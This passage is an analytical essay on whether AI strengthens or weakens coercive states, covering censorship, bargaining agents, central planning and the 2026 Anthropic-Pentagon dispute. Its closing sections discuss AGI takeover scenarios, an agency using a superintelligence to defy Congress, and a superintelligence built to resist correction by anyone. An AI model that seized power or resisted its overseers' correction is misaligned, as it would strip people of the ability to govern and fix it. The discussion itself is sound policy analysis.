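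That ignorance may get worse with time. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a model in which repression makes losing power more dangerous for a dictator, so he chooses loyal subordinates over competent ones and makes worse decisions. Such a ruler might be safer from a crowd in the capital but more likely to start a disastrous war. Rulers' mistakes probably contributed to most of the democratisations that Treisman examined, so a misinformed ruler may be less secure than he looks, even if he controls the streets.

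AI might correct some of this by measuring things directly. Satellite images of fields, for example, could have exposed the false harvest reports behind China's famine. But somebody would have had to show them to Mao, and good information does nothing unless officials act on it. Bullock and colleagues describe an AI system that identified fraudulent firms, which inspectors confirmed didn't exist. The tax department still followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure.

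### Hiding from the state, or flooding it

Citizens can use AI as well. Chinese internet users already get round the censors with puns and words that sound like forbidden ones. A model running on someone's own phone could invent a new code for each group of friends, or rewrite a message to disguise the author's style. Censors could use similar models to break the codes, though. A movement also can't hide completely if it is to grow, because strangers have to be able to find it and some of them will be police.

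Surveillance hasn't stopped people in China from protesting. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, a paper from the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, points to continuing protests over unpaid wages and seized land, and to the 2022 movement against COVID lockdowns, which grew for months despite heavy censorship. The party's control, the paper notes, relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police, who, unlike cameras, can choose to ignore what they see.

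The volume of messages might also overwhelm the police. If 10 million people each had ten AI agents, and each agent sent 1,000 messages a day, there would be 100 billion messages a day. A detector that wrongly flagged one message in a million would produce 100,000 false alarms a day. The state could still afford to scan everything, since the small model described earlier could read that many messages, at 100 tokens each, for $1 million a day. A government could also require agents to carry a registered identity, and if a few companies ran most of them, it could demand the companies' records. Overload is a more serious problem for the state if many people run agents on their own computers.

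Some writers expect AI to weaken autocracies. *Part One*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), argues that AI threatens authoritarian control of information more than search engines did, because search results were predictable and easy to block. A chatbot can phrase a forbidden idea in countless ways. China has responded by requiring companies to pass a security assessment before they offer a chatbot to the public. This works better against Chinese companies than against a foreign model that someone has already downloaded.

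*Algorithmic A-Legality* goes further and argues that authoritarian states are "just as vulnerable" as democracies to autonomous AI. In its account, the threat of punishment would not deter agents that control their own money and run on decentralised networks, so a state that relies on fear would lose its main tool. But software needs chips and electricity, and police can raid a data centre or punish the people who deal with the agents. That would be much harder if the agents ran abroad or on thousands of private machines. No government has yet lost power in this way.

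Surveillance also makes a state vulnerable, because the records it collects are worth stealing. In 2022 a hacker offered to sell what appeared to be Shanghai police files on about a billion people. Anyone who obtained a secret police force's files could use AI to search them for informers' names.

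## Could AI agents settle by agreement what states settle by force?

Governments use force for routine regulation as well as for silencing critics. They limit how much smoke factories may emit and how high builders may build, and they fine anyone who disobeys. Those who expect AI to replace such rules with agreements rely on an old argument in economics, that people could settle many of the underlying conflicts themselves if bargaining were easy enough.

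### Cattle, pasture and tin

In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the British economist Ronald Coase imagined a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's crops. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the law makes the cattle-raiser pay for damage, he will keep the third steer only if it earns him more than $3. If the law lets cattle roam, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to get rid of it, so keeping it still costs him the $3 he could have received. The herd is the same size either way, and the law affects only who pays whom. Economists call this the Coase theorem.

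Coase's result holds only if there are no transaction costs, which he called "a very unrealistic assumption". When smoke affects thousands of people, reaching and policing a deal may cost more than the deal is worth, and a government may do better by giving orders. Coase thought economists overrated regulation, but he added that this didn't establish where regulation should stop.

In her 2009 Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom presented evidence that people can manage shared resources without a central authority. In experiments, participants took less from a common pool when they were allowed to talk to each other, even though nothing forced them to keep their promises. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also cast doubt on the idea that governments always manage resources better than the people who use them.

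Elinor Ostrom's 1990 book *Governing the Commons* describes Törbel, a Swiss village where a 1517 rule barred anyone from grazing more cows on the common pasture than he could feed through the winter. A local official fined people who broke the rule and kept half the money. The villagers enforced the rule without a distant government, but they still relied on punishment. They also knew one another, whereas AI agents would have to enforce their agreements among strangers.

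The third idea comes from a 1945 essay by the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek. He argued that no planner can gather all the knowledge an economy uses, because it is scattered among millions of people, such as the shipper who knows which boats are half empty. Prices let people respond to knowledge that others hold. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

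### An agent for every citizen

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), proposes using AI to make Coase's bargains practical. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. Everyone would have an AI agent that learned what they wanted and bargained for them all day. An asthmatic child's family might have their agent charge diesel trucks a high price to enter their street. A truck's agent would pay or choose another route. If a neighbour in labour had to reach the hospital, everyone's agents would drop the price to zero to clear the road for her.

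Agents could also organise people. Krier imagines a factory that wants to pollute more, and 10,000 residents whose agents instantly form a coalition and name a price. The economist Randall Holcombe argues that politics already works by bargaining, but only among the elite, who can easily negotiate with each other, while the masses are shut out because organising is too difficult for them. If he is right, agents that make bargaining easier could give ordinary people real political power.

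In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues consider how such agents would affect markets. They expect AI to cut transaction costs sharply. It could also rank thousands of jobs or flats for someone, which would make it practical to use better methods of matching people with them.

But markets can become congested when AI makes it easy to act. When anyone can apply for a hundred jobs, employers receive more applications than they can read, and a careful cover letter no longer shows that the applicant is keen. Firms may also respond to shopping agents by making their prices harder to compare. Shahidi and colleagues note that many economists expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, which mostly didn't happen. They leave open whether people would be better off overall.

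Agents may also miss deals that people would find. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a seller's agent that offers a discount only after three refusals and a buyer's agent that walks away after two. They never agree, even if both owners would have been happy with the discounted price. Better agents might learn to avoid this, but there is little evidence. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test of whether self-interested AI agents can reach cooperation by bargaining, and says that contracts such agents negotiate and carry out themselves are largely unexplored.

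### A factory and fifty residents

Suppose a factory would gain 100 from opening, and its smoke would harm each of 50 residents by 1.6. The residents have a right to clean air, so the factory has to buy their consent. A deal would create a surplus of

$$100 - 50 \times 1.6 = 20$$

If transaction costs are 1 per resident, bargaining costs 50 and the deal fails. If AI lowers them to 0.01, bargaining costs 0.5 and the deal leaves 19.5 for the two sides to share. The deal is worth making at any cost below 0.4 per resident. Lowering these costs is the strongest part of the case for bargaining agents, since many worthwhile agreements probably fail only because they are too much trouble to make.

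A deal is harder to reach if each resident has a veto. If 49 of them accept 1.6 each, the factory pays them 78.4. After the 0.5 for bargaining, 21.1 is left, and the last resident can demand all of it, over thirteen times the harm she suffers. If two residents each demand that much, the deal collapses. It also collapses if all 50 ask for 2 instead of 1.6. Some people might refuse at any price. If each resident independently had a 2 percent chance of doing so, the chance that none would is about 36 percent.

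Easier bargaining does nothing to stop holdouts and may encourage them. People often settle because haggling takes up their time, but Shahidi and colleagues point out that an AI agent can go on negotiating for months at little cost. A stubborn resident could leave the negotiations over the factory to her agent and stop thinking about them.

Krier suggests that residents join a bargaining club. Each privately enters the least she would accept, and the club makes the factory a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same price for every member. He argues that exaggerating this minimum would be pointless, since it might prevent a deal and wouldn't raise anyone's payment.

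This would stop one resident from taking 21.1, but members could still gain by exaggerating. If one enters 1.9 and the rest honestly enter 1.6, the price has to be at least 1.9 to satisfy everyone. The factory can afford that, so every member gains an extra 0.3. The club also works badly when the smoke harms some people much more than others. Suppose it harms 49 residents by 1.5 each and an asthmatic child's family by 6.5. The total harm is still 80, but paying everyone 6.5 would cost the factory 325, so either a good deal fails or the club has to overrule the family.

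In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation and can't be sure that a worthwhile deal exists. They proved that if either may walk away and nobody subsidises them, no set of rules can guarantee that every worthwhile deal goes through. An AI that could prove its owner's true valuation would avoid this problem, but people might not want an agent that revealed the lowest price they would take.

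Krier suggests two further remedies. One is a tax on the price a resident claims, so someone who put the harm at 21 would pay tax on 21. The other would make any coalition that blocks a project compensate the people who lose out as a result, such as tenants who would have had cheaper homes. Both might well defeat holdouts, but both would require somebody to collect money from people who never agreed to pay it.

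### Who owns the air?

If the factory instead has the right to pollute, it opens without asking anyone, because it gains 100 and the residents would pay at most 80 to stop it. The smoke is the same as when a deal succeeds, but the residents bear the loss of 80 without compensation.

Krier says that deciding who starts with which rights is a constitutional choice. He would begin with the rights that courts have worked out over centuries and let democratic politics change them. That is reasonable in a country with fair courts and elections. Under a dictator, the existing rights are largely what he and his predecessors decided. If the law gives him the land, agents would help people bargain over how much rent to pay him.

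Inequality affects the bargaining as well as the starting point. Krier notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, and he expects agents to become just as cheap. But Shahidi and colleagues think an agent's performance may depend on how much computing power it uses, in which case a rich company could buy a better negotiator than its neighbours could. Krier would offer people vouchers for agents. Even with identical agents, a factory would pay least to pollute where people most needed the money. Krier would therefore settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal vote. A vote binds the people who lose it, so on those questions his system would still be a government, though perhaps a more responsive one.

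It also matters who supplies the agents. Shahidi and colleagues compare an agent provided by an online platform to the shoes that a bowling alley lends its customers. Such an agent is convenient but may steer people towards what the platform wants to sell. A coercive state could require everyone to use an agent it had approved.

Coalitions of agents need identity checks, because one person could pretend to be a thousand residents and collect a thousand payments. Possible solutions include digital identity cards and iris scans, but either could require a register of everyone who takes part, which would make society more legible to whoever held the register.

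### People who won't join in

Some useful things benefit people whether or not they pay. Suppose a flood wall costs 100 and would be worth 3 to each of 50 residents. It is well worth building, and 34 of them could split the cost and still come out slightly ahead. But each resident would rather be one of the other 16, who get the wall for nothing, so an AI agent that served its owner faithfully would try to keep him out of the deal.

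The residents could agree that nobody pays unless everyone does. This prevents free riding, but it again gives each resident a veto. Governments usually solve the problem by taxing everyone.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) finds a similar problem among companies. A firm that replaces its workers with AI keeps all the savings, but those workers then spend less at every firm. All the firms might be better off automating less, but in the paper's model an agreement to do so fails even when negotiating is free, because each firm gains by staying out. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026), a survey, reports a more hopeful result. AI agents that learn as they go may miss the best outcome when property rights are unclear, but a suitable system of payments can restore something like Coase's result.

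Some people have no interest in a deal. Krier accepts that agents can do little about someone who wants to release a deadly germ, since that person isn't a market participant and no price would compensate the victims. Krier leaves such cases to the state. Others may have better reasons to refuse, such as a family that won't sell its ancestors' graves at any price. A system built on the assumption that everything has a price would treat that family as a holdout.

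### Who makes people keep their promises?

If a trucking company agrees to pay for using a street and then doesn't, somebody has to make it pay. Krier would handle many small deals by having an independent system hold the money until both sides had done their part, and by giving cheats a bad reputation. For the rest he relies on courts, which he calls a "non-negotiable role for the state". In his proposal, the state also defines property rights, punishes crime and bans catastrophic weapons. He criticises people who think AI will make the state unnecessary almost as firmly as he criticises those who want to put AI under central control.

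The best-known proposal for replacing orders with agreements therefore keeps a coercive state, though one with fewer functions. The economist James Buchanan points out in *The Coase Theorem and the Theory of the State* that Coase's theory had the same limit. People can reach efficient agreements without further government help, but only after a government has defined their rights and while it enforces their contracts. AI might make enforcement cheaper, for example by settling small disputes in seconds, but someone must still be able to overpower a person who ignores the ruling.

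A commenter on the Cosmos Institute website, which published Krier's essay, worried that people with better agents could cheat the payment system and bribe whoever was supposed to stop them. A strong and honest court would be hard to cheat or bribe, but a court strong enough to discipline the richest agent owners would also be worth capturing.

The computer scientist Mark Miller has a more ambitious version of the same hope. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, which he wrote with Peterson and Duettmann, argues that civilisation is already a superintelligence. A box containing an industrial civilisation would solve far more of the problems passed in through a window than a box containing one clever person. In their view, civilisation has no single goal, but it tends to develop in directions that benefit some people without making others worse off, because much of it consists of voluntary exchanges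 that both sides expect to gain from. They would rather strengthen this process than try to build one AI with perfect values. Many AIs with different owners would join the network of exchange, and none would be able to dominate the rest.

They are reassured that civilisation has so far survived powerful corporations and governments, which they also count as superintelligences. But those organisations were made of people who could refuse orders, and many of them conquered widely. The plan also depends on powerful AIs preferring trade to force.

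Peterson and colleagues consider protecting this voluntary order with a network of automatic monitors that would watch for dangerous weapons and for faults in one another. The network would maintain "an effective monopoly of force", which is very close to Weber's definition of a state. Spreading control over many monitors might make the system harder to abuse than a police force under one president. But everyone would have to switch it on at the same time, and whoever was ready first would be tempted to attack. Peterson and colleagues see no simple answer to this problem.

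### Buying out a dictator

If bargaining took no time or effort, people could in theory pay a dictator to leave. Suppose an economy produces 100 a year, of which the dictator takes 30 and his subjects keep 70. It would produce 150 if people didn't have to fear him. His subjects could offer him 50 a year to retire and keep 100 themselves, so both sides would gain.

Neither the ruler nor the people can trust the other to keep the agreement. Once the ruler has given up his army, the people have no reason to keep paying him. If he keeps it, he has no reason to settle for the agreed payment of 50. No court can enforce the agreement against him as it could enforce a contract between ordinary people. According to the political Coase theorem, political opponents would reach efficient agreements if bargaining had no costs. Daron Acemoglu has argued that the theorem fails because of this lack of trust.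 The same problem made it hard for nineteenth-century elites to buy off the poor with promises.

Charles Taylor's case shows why a ruler might hesitate to trade power for asylum. In 2003 he resigned as president of Liberia and accepted asylum in Nigeria. Three years later Nigeria agreed to hand him over, and he is now serving a 50-year sentence for war crimes in Sierra Leone. The result was just, but other dictators will have noticed that an offer of asylum can be withdrawn.

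*The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to bind themselves to a promise, even when using them required some players to give up power. This suggests that AI would help more by making promises binding than by making communication easier.

Krier recognises the problem and hopes that public records and automatic audits would discourage rulers from seizing what belongs to others. They might well restrain a mayor who has to face voters, but a dictator can switch off the audits or own the company that runs them. In principle, he and his opponents could give control of the army's machines to an AI that enforced their agreement and that neither side could retrain. But he would have little reason to do so while he was secure, and his opponents would have to believe that he had kept no back door.

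### A better planner

AI may help the people who give orders as much as the people who bargain. Hayek's essay was part of a long debate about whether a socialist government could run an economy without markets. The economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner thought a well-informed planning board could set prices itself. Hayek replied that no board could ever be well enough informed, and the Soviet Union's shortages seemed to prove him right.

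Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens his reply. They model a business with a headquarters and local managers, such as a chain of cafés. As long as only a café's manager can know what her neighbourhood likes, the business does best if she owns the café, because an owner keeps more of the reward for learning about her customers. If AI can record what she knows and send it to headquarters, the advantage of local ownership shrinks.

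AI could also let headquarters keep track of more cafés at once. Let $N$ be the number of managers and $K$ the number of cafés that headquarters can follow. Let $\lambda$ be how many times more productive extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the cafés, and $\alpha$ the share of an uncoordinated café's productivity that a manager could achieve without headquarters. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to do better when

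$$\lambda > \frac{N}{K}\left(1 + \frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right)$$

With ten managers and $\alpha = 0.3$, coordination must make effort about 6.8 times as productive if headquarters can follow only two cafés. If AI lets headquarters follow all ten, 1.4 times is enough.

Some businesses have already moved in this direction. In the 1980s the Mrs. Fields cookie chain used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to bake and when to hand out free samples. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest firms' share of American retailing rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent. Most of that rise came before modern AI, so it shows only that better information technology can accompany larger firms.

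A large firm is also a poor model for a planned economy. It buys its supplies at market prices, and as Coase pointed out, it has competitors who may do the same work more cheaply, while a government can avoid the market altogether. If a retail chain misjudges what its customers want, they can shop elsewhere, but people under a planning ministry have no alternative. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, the economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that their reasoning about firms extends to command economies. He adds that headquarters holds a lot of valuable knowledge. A café owner who belongs to a chain might leave it if AI gave her the chain's skill in marketing and managing supplies.

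Strange Loop Canon's *Why Coase needs Hayek* describes a small experiment in which AI models did better in a market than under a manager. The models attempted 15 tasks in coding, reasoning and writing. Under the managed system, a strong model divided the work among others and revised the result. In the market, three models bid for each task, and a second model could try if the first failed. The managed system scored 6.7 out of 10 and cost $5.33. The market scored 7.2 and cost $1.34, although the models were bad at judging which tasks they could do. A strong model working alone also scored 7.2, for $1.69. Fifteen tasks are too few to settle an argument about whole economies, and the market seems to have won mainly because it allowed second attempts, which a planner could allow too.

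Acemoglu (2023), in *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, accepts that AI could in theory make central planning work, but expects even well-meant centralisation to have economic and political costs. One possible cost, which also applies to bargaining agents, is the loss of shared knowledge. In the model that Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) present in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, people stop learning things for themselves once AI advice is accurate enough. The general knowledge that everyone shares then disappears, even though the personal advice remains good. An economy run on such advice would work well at first, but would stop doing so when it needed something new.

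A planner would also need to know what people want, and Krier's agents would constantly be learning this. He suggests using cryptography so that agents could bargain without revealing their owners' private wishes. If a government obtained the records anyway, it would have much of the knowledge that Hayek said no planner could collect, including the smallest payment each person would accept to keep quiet.

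## Would power move to governments, companies, armed groups or citizens?

Krier's bargaining agents would still need a state to run the courts. But a government could lose its functions without anyone planning it, if AI helped everyone else work faster while officials carried on as before.

### Agencies that fall behind

Samuel Hammond, one of Bullock's co-authors, describes how this might happen in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays for the Foundation for American Innovation. He borrows another of Coase's ideas, that a company does a job itself when finding and supervising an outsider would be too much trouble. Hammond thinks governments grew for similar reasons. Cities licensed taxi drivers, for instance, partly because passengers couldn't check a stranger's record before getting into his car. Uber's ratings and tracking solved that problem. In New York, taxis' share of trips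 fell from about 90 percent to about 10 percent in five years, and private platforms took over much of the regulating.

Hammond expects AI to overwhelm one government agency after another. In his scenario, new drugs pile up at the regulator until patients buy them on grey markets. AI accountants make tax returns so complicated that the tax office can audit hardly anyone. AI-written lawsuits swamp the courts, so businesses take their disputes to private arbitrators, whose AI judges can rule in an afternoon. By the 2040s, many cities have become company towns with checkpoints, militias roam the countryside, and only scattered enclaves, some of them flourishing, keep the United States from being a failed state. He calls this informed speculation about what might happen if the US government barely changes.

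People in such a town might live under more coercion than before, even though the state had shrunk. Hammond notes that private companies don't have to respect people's rights the way governments do. The US Constitution stops the police from forcing a suspect to incriminate himself, but it wouldn't stop a landlord from using cameras that detect when tenants are lying. Tenants could leave only if somewhere else would accept them.

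Some evidence goes against the forecast. New York regulated ride-hailing platforms, capping the number of cars in 2018 and setting minimum pay for drivers soon afterwards. Hammond himself cites research by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the United States between 1817 and 1905. As railways and telegraph lines spread, politicians could monitor distant officials, and the federal bureaucracy grew. AI also makes officials easier to supervise, so it could enlarge the state in the same way.

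Hammond expects AI to weaken liberal states, which coerce people least, because their constitutions limit what they may monitor and because businesses adopt AI faster than government agencies do. Neither reason applies to a government like China's, whose police were buying face-recognition software years ago.

### Why people might ask for more policing

Small groups could also gain the power to kill on a scale only governments can manage today. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid technological progress would make it cheaper and easier to engineer a deadly germ, and that a drone swarm already costs much less than protection against one.

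Being able to destroy a city wouldn't enable an armed group to govern it. Armed groups usually come to rule where the state has failed to keep order, as Hammond says of the Taliban in Afghanistan. Where the state still works, people who fear such groups are more likely to ask it for protection.

Nick Bostrom made the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear weapon out of glass, metal and a battery. He hypothesises that if people keep inventing things, they will eventually reach technologies that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means that states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing terrible acts, nothing reliably restrains the states themselves, and among billions of people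 a few will want to cause destruction even if they suffer for it.

The number of people who have the weapon matters more than how wicked the average person is. Suppose that in any year one person in a million would attempt a massacre if he could. If only 1,000 specialists know how to make the weapon, the world can expect one attempt in a thousand years. If AI gives 10 million people the same ability, the expected number of attempts each year is

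$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$$

To reduce successful attacks to one a century, police would have to stop 99.9 percent of attempts. Ordinary policing can't do that, because it mostly begins after a crime.

Bostrom imagines a surveillance system that might prevent attacks with widely available technology. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He doesn't recommend building this system or claim that his vulnerable world hypothesis is true, and he recognises that a tyrant could abuse the system. But after one or two attacks, voters might freely choose it, and the spread of dangerous technology could then produce a despotic Leviathan through a democratic election.

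Some defences don't involve watching people. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests indoor ultraviolet lights to protect against germs, stockpiles of protective equipment, and systems for tracking new diseases. If these made each biological attack less deadly, the police wouldn't need to stop as many. But they would do nothing against drones. Restricting the most capable AI to a few companies would make it harder for a murderer to get help from it, but it would give those companies, and any government able to command them, more power over everyone else.

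### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, fought over two of the uses of AI that would matter most to a coercive ruler. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) follows the dispute through a later court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still banned the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. In March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

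Both sides have a point. Voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, so it seems wrong for a company to decide how a country may defend itself. But "lawful" is a weak limit if the law was written before one machine could read everybody's messages. And if machines replace the soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, the supplier may be one of the few left who can.

Two courts have issued conflicting rulings. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, sided with Anthropic. She held that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but couldn't turn a contract dispute into a wider campaign, which had included telling military contractors not to do unrelated business with the company (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). Lin wrote that the government had wanted to "make a public example" of Anthropic for its "arrogance" (ABC News,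 *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unsettled contract could make the model unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" wasn't the kind of risk the law covered.

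ABC News reported that Lin's ruling remained in effect after the appeal, so for now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems but can't cut Anthropic off from the rest of its business. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the panel's ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November Morse wrote that a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

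The government has gained power over its suppliers, since each now knows what it may lose by refusing. Anthropic still kept its terms, but they restrict only what people do with Claude. If the Pentagon buys a model from a company without such terms, Americans are no safer from surveillance than if Anthropic had given in. General Xu's refusal to lead his troops into Beijing in 1989 had the same weakness, because other officers led them instead.

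### Access, audits and subpoenas

The government also tried to control which models companies could release, with mixed results. In June it issued an executive order asking developers for access to advanced models before release. According to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), the final order requested one month of early access, down from 90 days in a previous draft. But also in June, export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable and Mythos models from the public. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this use of export controls unprecedented. By September Anthropic was offering a public model again.

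The think tank adds that in August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for the most capable models but didn't publish it. Voters therefore couldn't see what the government was asking of the companies or offering in return.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which run much of the world's cloud computing, did not sign. The signatories promised internal controls, outside audits and board supervision. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the commitments were voluntary, though the White House was considering making them legally binding.

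The White House announced the Accord's first deadlines on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, it is to have minimum standards for those controls in place, and it will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

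The government has gained influence over the companies, but not much control. A company that missed a deadline would break a promise but no law, and it hires its own auditor. The controls also address only one danger. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement on making sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The controls would not stop an official from using an obedient model to spy on people.

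The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer law, can issue demands that, unlike the Accord, have legal force. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands for documents on safety incidents and safeguards, each more than 50 pages long, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). These demands come before any lawsuit and don't prove that either company did anything wrong. The FTC can learn things about the companies that the public can't, and whether citizens benefit depends on what it does with that information.

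Hammond's scenario of states retreating before private power doesn't fit these events, in which the government could punish a leading AI company, question its executives and take its models off the market. Although the company had one of the world's most capable models, it fought the government in 2026 by hiring lawyers, and the strongest restraint on the government was a judge. The contest might go differently if a company could defend itself with AI. Forethought's work on secret loyalties describes how insiders might even take over the government.

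### Why no state wants to disarm first

Even a government that wanted to rely less on force would have to consider the threat from its neighbours. The American sociologist Charles Tilly counted about five hundred more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and about twenty-five in 1900. He wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war". In his account, a ruler needed an army to survive, and had to pay for it with taxes or loans. He needed officials to assess and collect the money, and they stayed on after the war. Rulers without such officials tended to lose their land to rulers who had them.

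Hammond, who was an anarchist in his teens, says this kind of history changed his mind. If a country broke up into small communities that people could join and leave freely, the stronger ones would conquer the weaker ones, or the weak would merge for protection. The result would soon look like a set of states. He allows that dramatic technological change might alter this.

In Tilly's account, war also gave subjects bargaining power. When they resisted a new tax, a ruler who needed money quickly often had to grant them rights or an assembly to get it. If AI supplied the soldiers and the revenue, foreign threats would still push rulers to build stronger states, but rulers would have less need to make such concessions.

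Military pressure on states has eased since the period Tilly studied. Very few countries have disappeared through conquest since 1945, and some have survived for decades with hardly any government. A small state might therefore disarm without disaster, as Costa Rica did when it abolished its army in 1948. Giving up military AI would be much riskier for a great power whose rivals kept theirs. Poland–Lithuania's nobles kept the crown weak to protect their own liberty, and three neighbours eventually divided the country between them.

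*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a nuclear power might attack a rival it expected to develop a perfect missile defence, before that defence was ready. Authoritarian governments might also industrialise faster with AI, because they can force people to save more and can ignore environmental rules. If so, competition between states would favour the most coercive ones.

Rivals could instead disarm together, and AI might help. The paper suggests that two countries could agree to build limits into their automated armies, or let a neutral "treaty bot" enforce a deal. This would be much better than trusting each other's word. But each side could check only the machines it knew about, and a secret second army would be most useful to a country whose rival had kept the treaty.

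### What a decisive lead could mean

Under ordinary exponential growth, a country one year ahead of its rival stays ahead by the same ratio for ever. If growth itself keeps speeding up, the gap widens. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this with a follower whose economy at time $t$ is $e^{t^2}$ and a leader one step further along the same curve. The leader's economy is larger by a factor of

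$$\frac{e^{(t+1)^2}}{e^{t^2}} = e^{2t+1}$$

In this toy example, the leader is about 20 times as large at $t=1$ and about 150 times as large at $t=2$. No economy could follow such a curve for long, and real followers often catch up by copying, spying or hiring the leader's engineers.

Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if a lead like this came from building AGI first. Whoever ran the project would decide what the AI obeyed. If the AI quickly improved itself into a superintelligence, the project might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other country without bloodshed. It would then be, in practice, an unelected world government. Forethought calls this speculative. It depends on AI progress being very fast, lasting a long time and needing little outside help.

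Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely to reach that position, because its own government can watch it and take it over. The export controls of June 2026 make this plausible. A government has no authority above it, but other countries could try to force it to share the AI by threatening war or withholding parts that chip factories need.

If this scenario is realistic, Forethought thinks it would be better for a coalition of democracies to build AGI than for a single company or country, because if one member's government turned authoritarian, the others could resist it. The arrangement would be temporary, with a date for renegotiating it. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes so that none could outvote the rest by creating millions of digital citizens. Countries outside the coalition would get large benefits and believable promises that it would respect their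 sovereignty, since they might otherwise bomb the project.

This is in some tension with Forethought's report on coups, which raised concerns about even a single national project. A coalition makes one project safer only if its members share real control. If all the data centres were in one country, its government could seize them and ignore the other members' votes. The note explicitly covers only one scenario and doesn't recommend such a project overall.

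### Would superintelligence end liberal democracy?

Michael Dickens argues in *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* that it makes little difference who builds artificial superintelligence (ASI) first. He imagines that DARPA, a US military research agency, builds the first one and that the head of the programme decides to take power. If the president sends troops to the data centres, the superintelligence defeats them. If Congress orders the agency to hand over the AI, the agency can refuse. Democracy might continue, but only if the person in charge allowed it. This would be true even if the AI did exactly what its owner wanted.

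Dickens sees two ways to prevent a dictatorship. One is for AI to progress slowly and for control of it to be widely spread, so that no new generation could overpower all the copies of the last. He thinks this would be hard to arrange, because the best models need enormous computers and companies have reasons not to share them. The other is for the superintelligence to protect people's liberties and refuse orders to violate them. But to withstand a would-be dictator, it would have to resist correction by anyone, so its makers couldn't fix a mistake in its design.

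Some readers of the essay thought officials would behave better than this. One expected DARPA to hand the AI over to the government, or the government to step in first, and pointed out that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb, didn't use it to take over. The same reader noted that when Anthropic found that Mythos was good at breaking into computers, it began fixing software instead of stealing from banks.

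These examples show that people don't always take power when they can. Oppenheimer's case is a poor comparison, because he would have needed air crews to drop the bomb and an army to occupy anything afterwards. A better one is America's four-year monopoly on the bomb, when the country could have tried to dominate the world and didn't. But it had only about fifty bombs at the end of 1948 and no machines that could govern a conquered country. Handing a superintelligence to the president would only change who might become a dictator. The reader, who isn't American, worried that more than 95 percent of humanity would have no say in what happened next.

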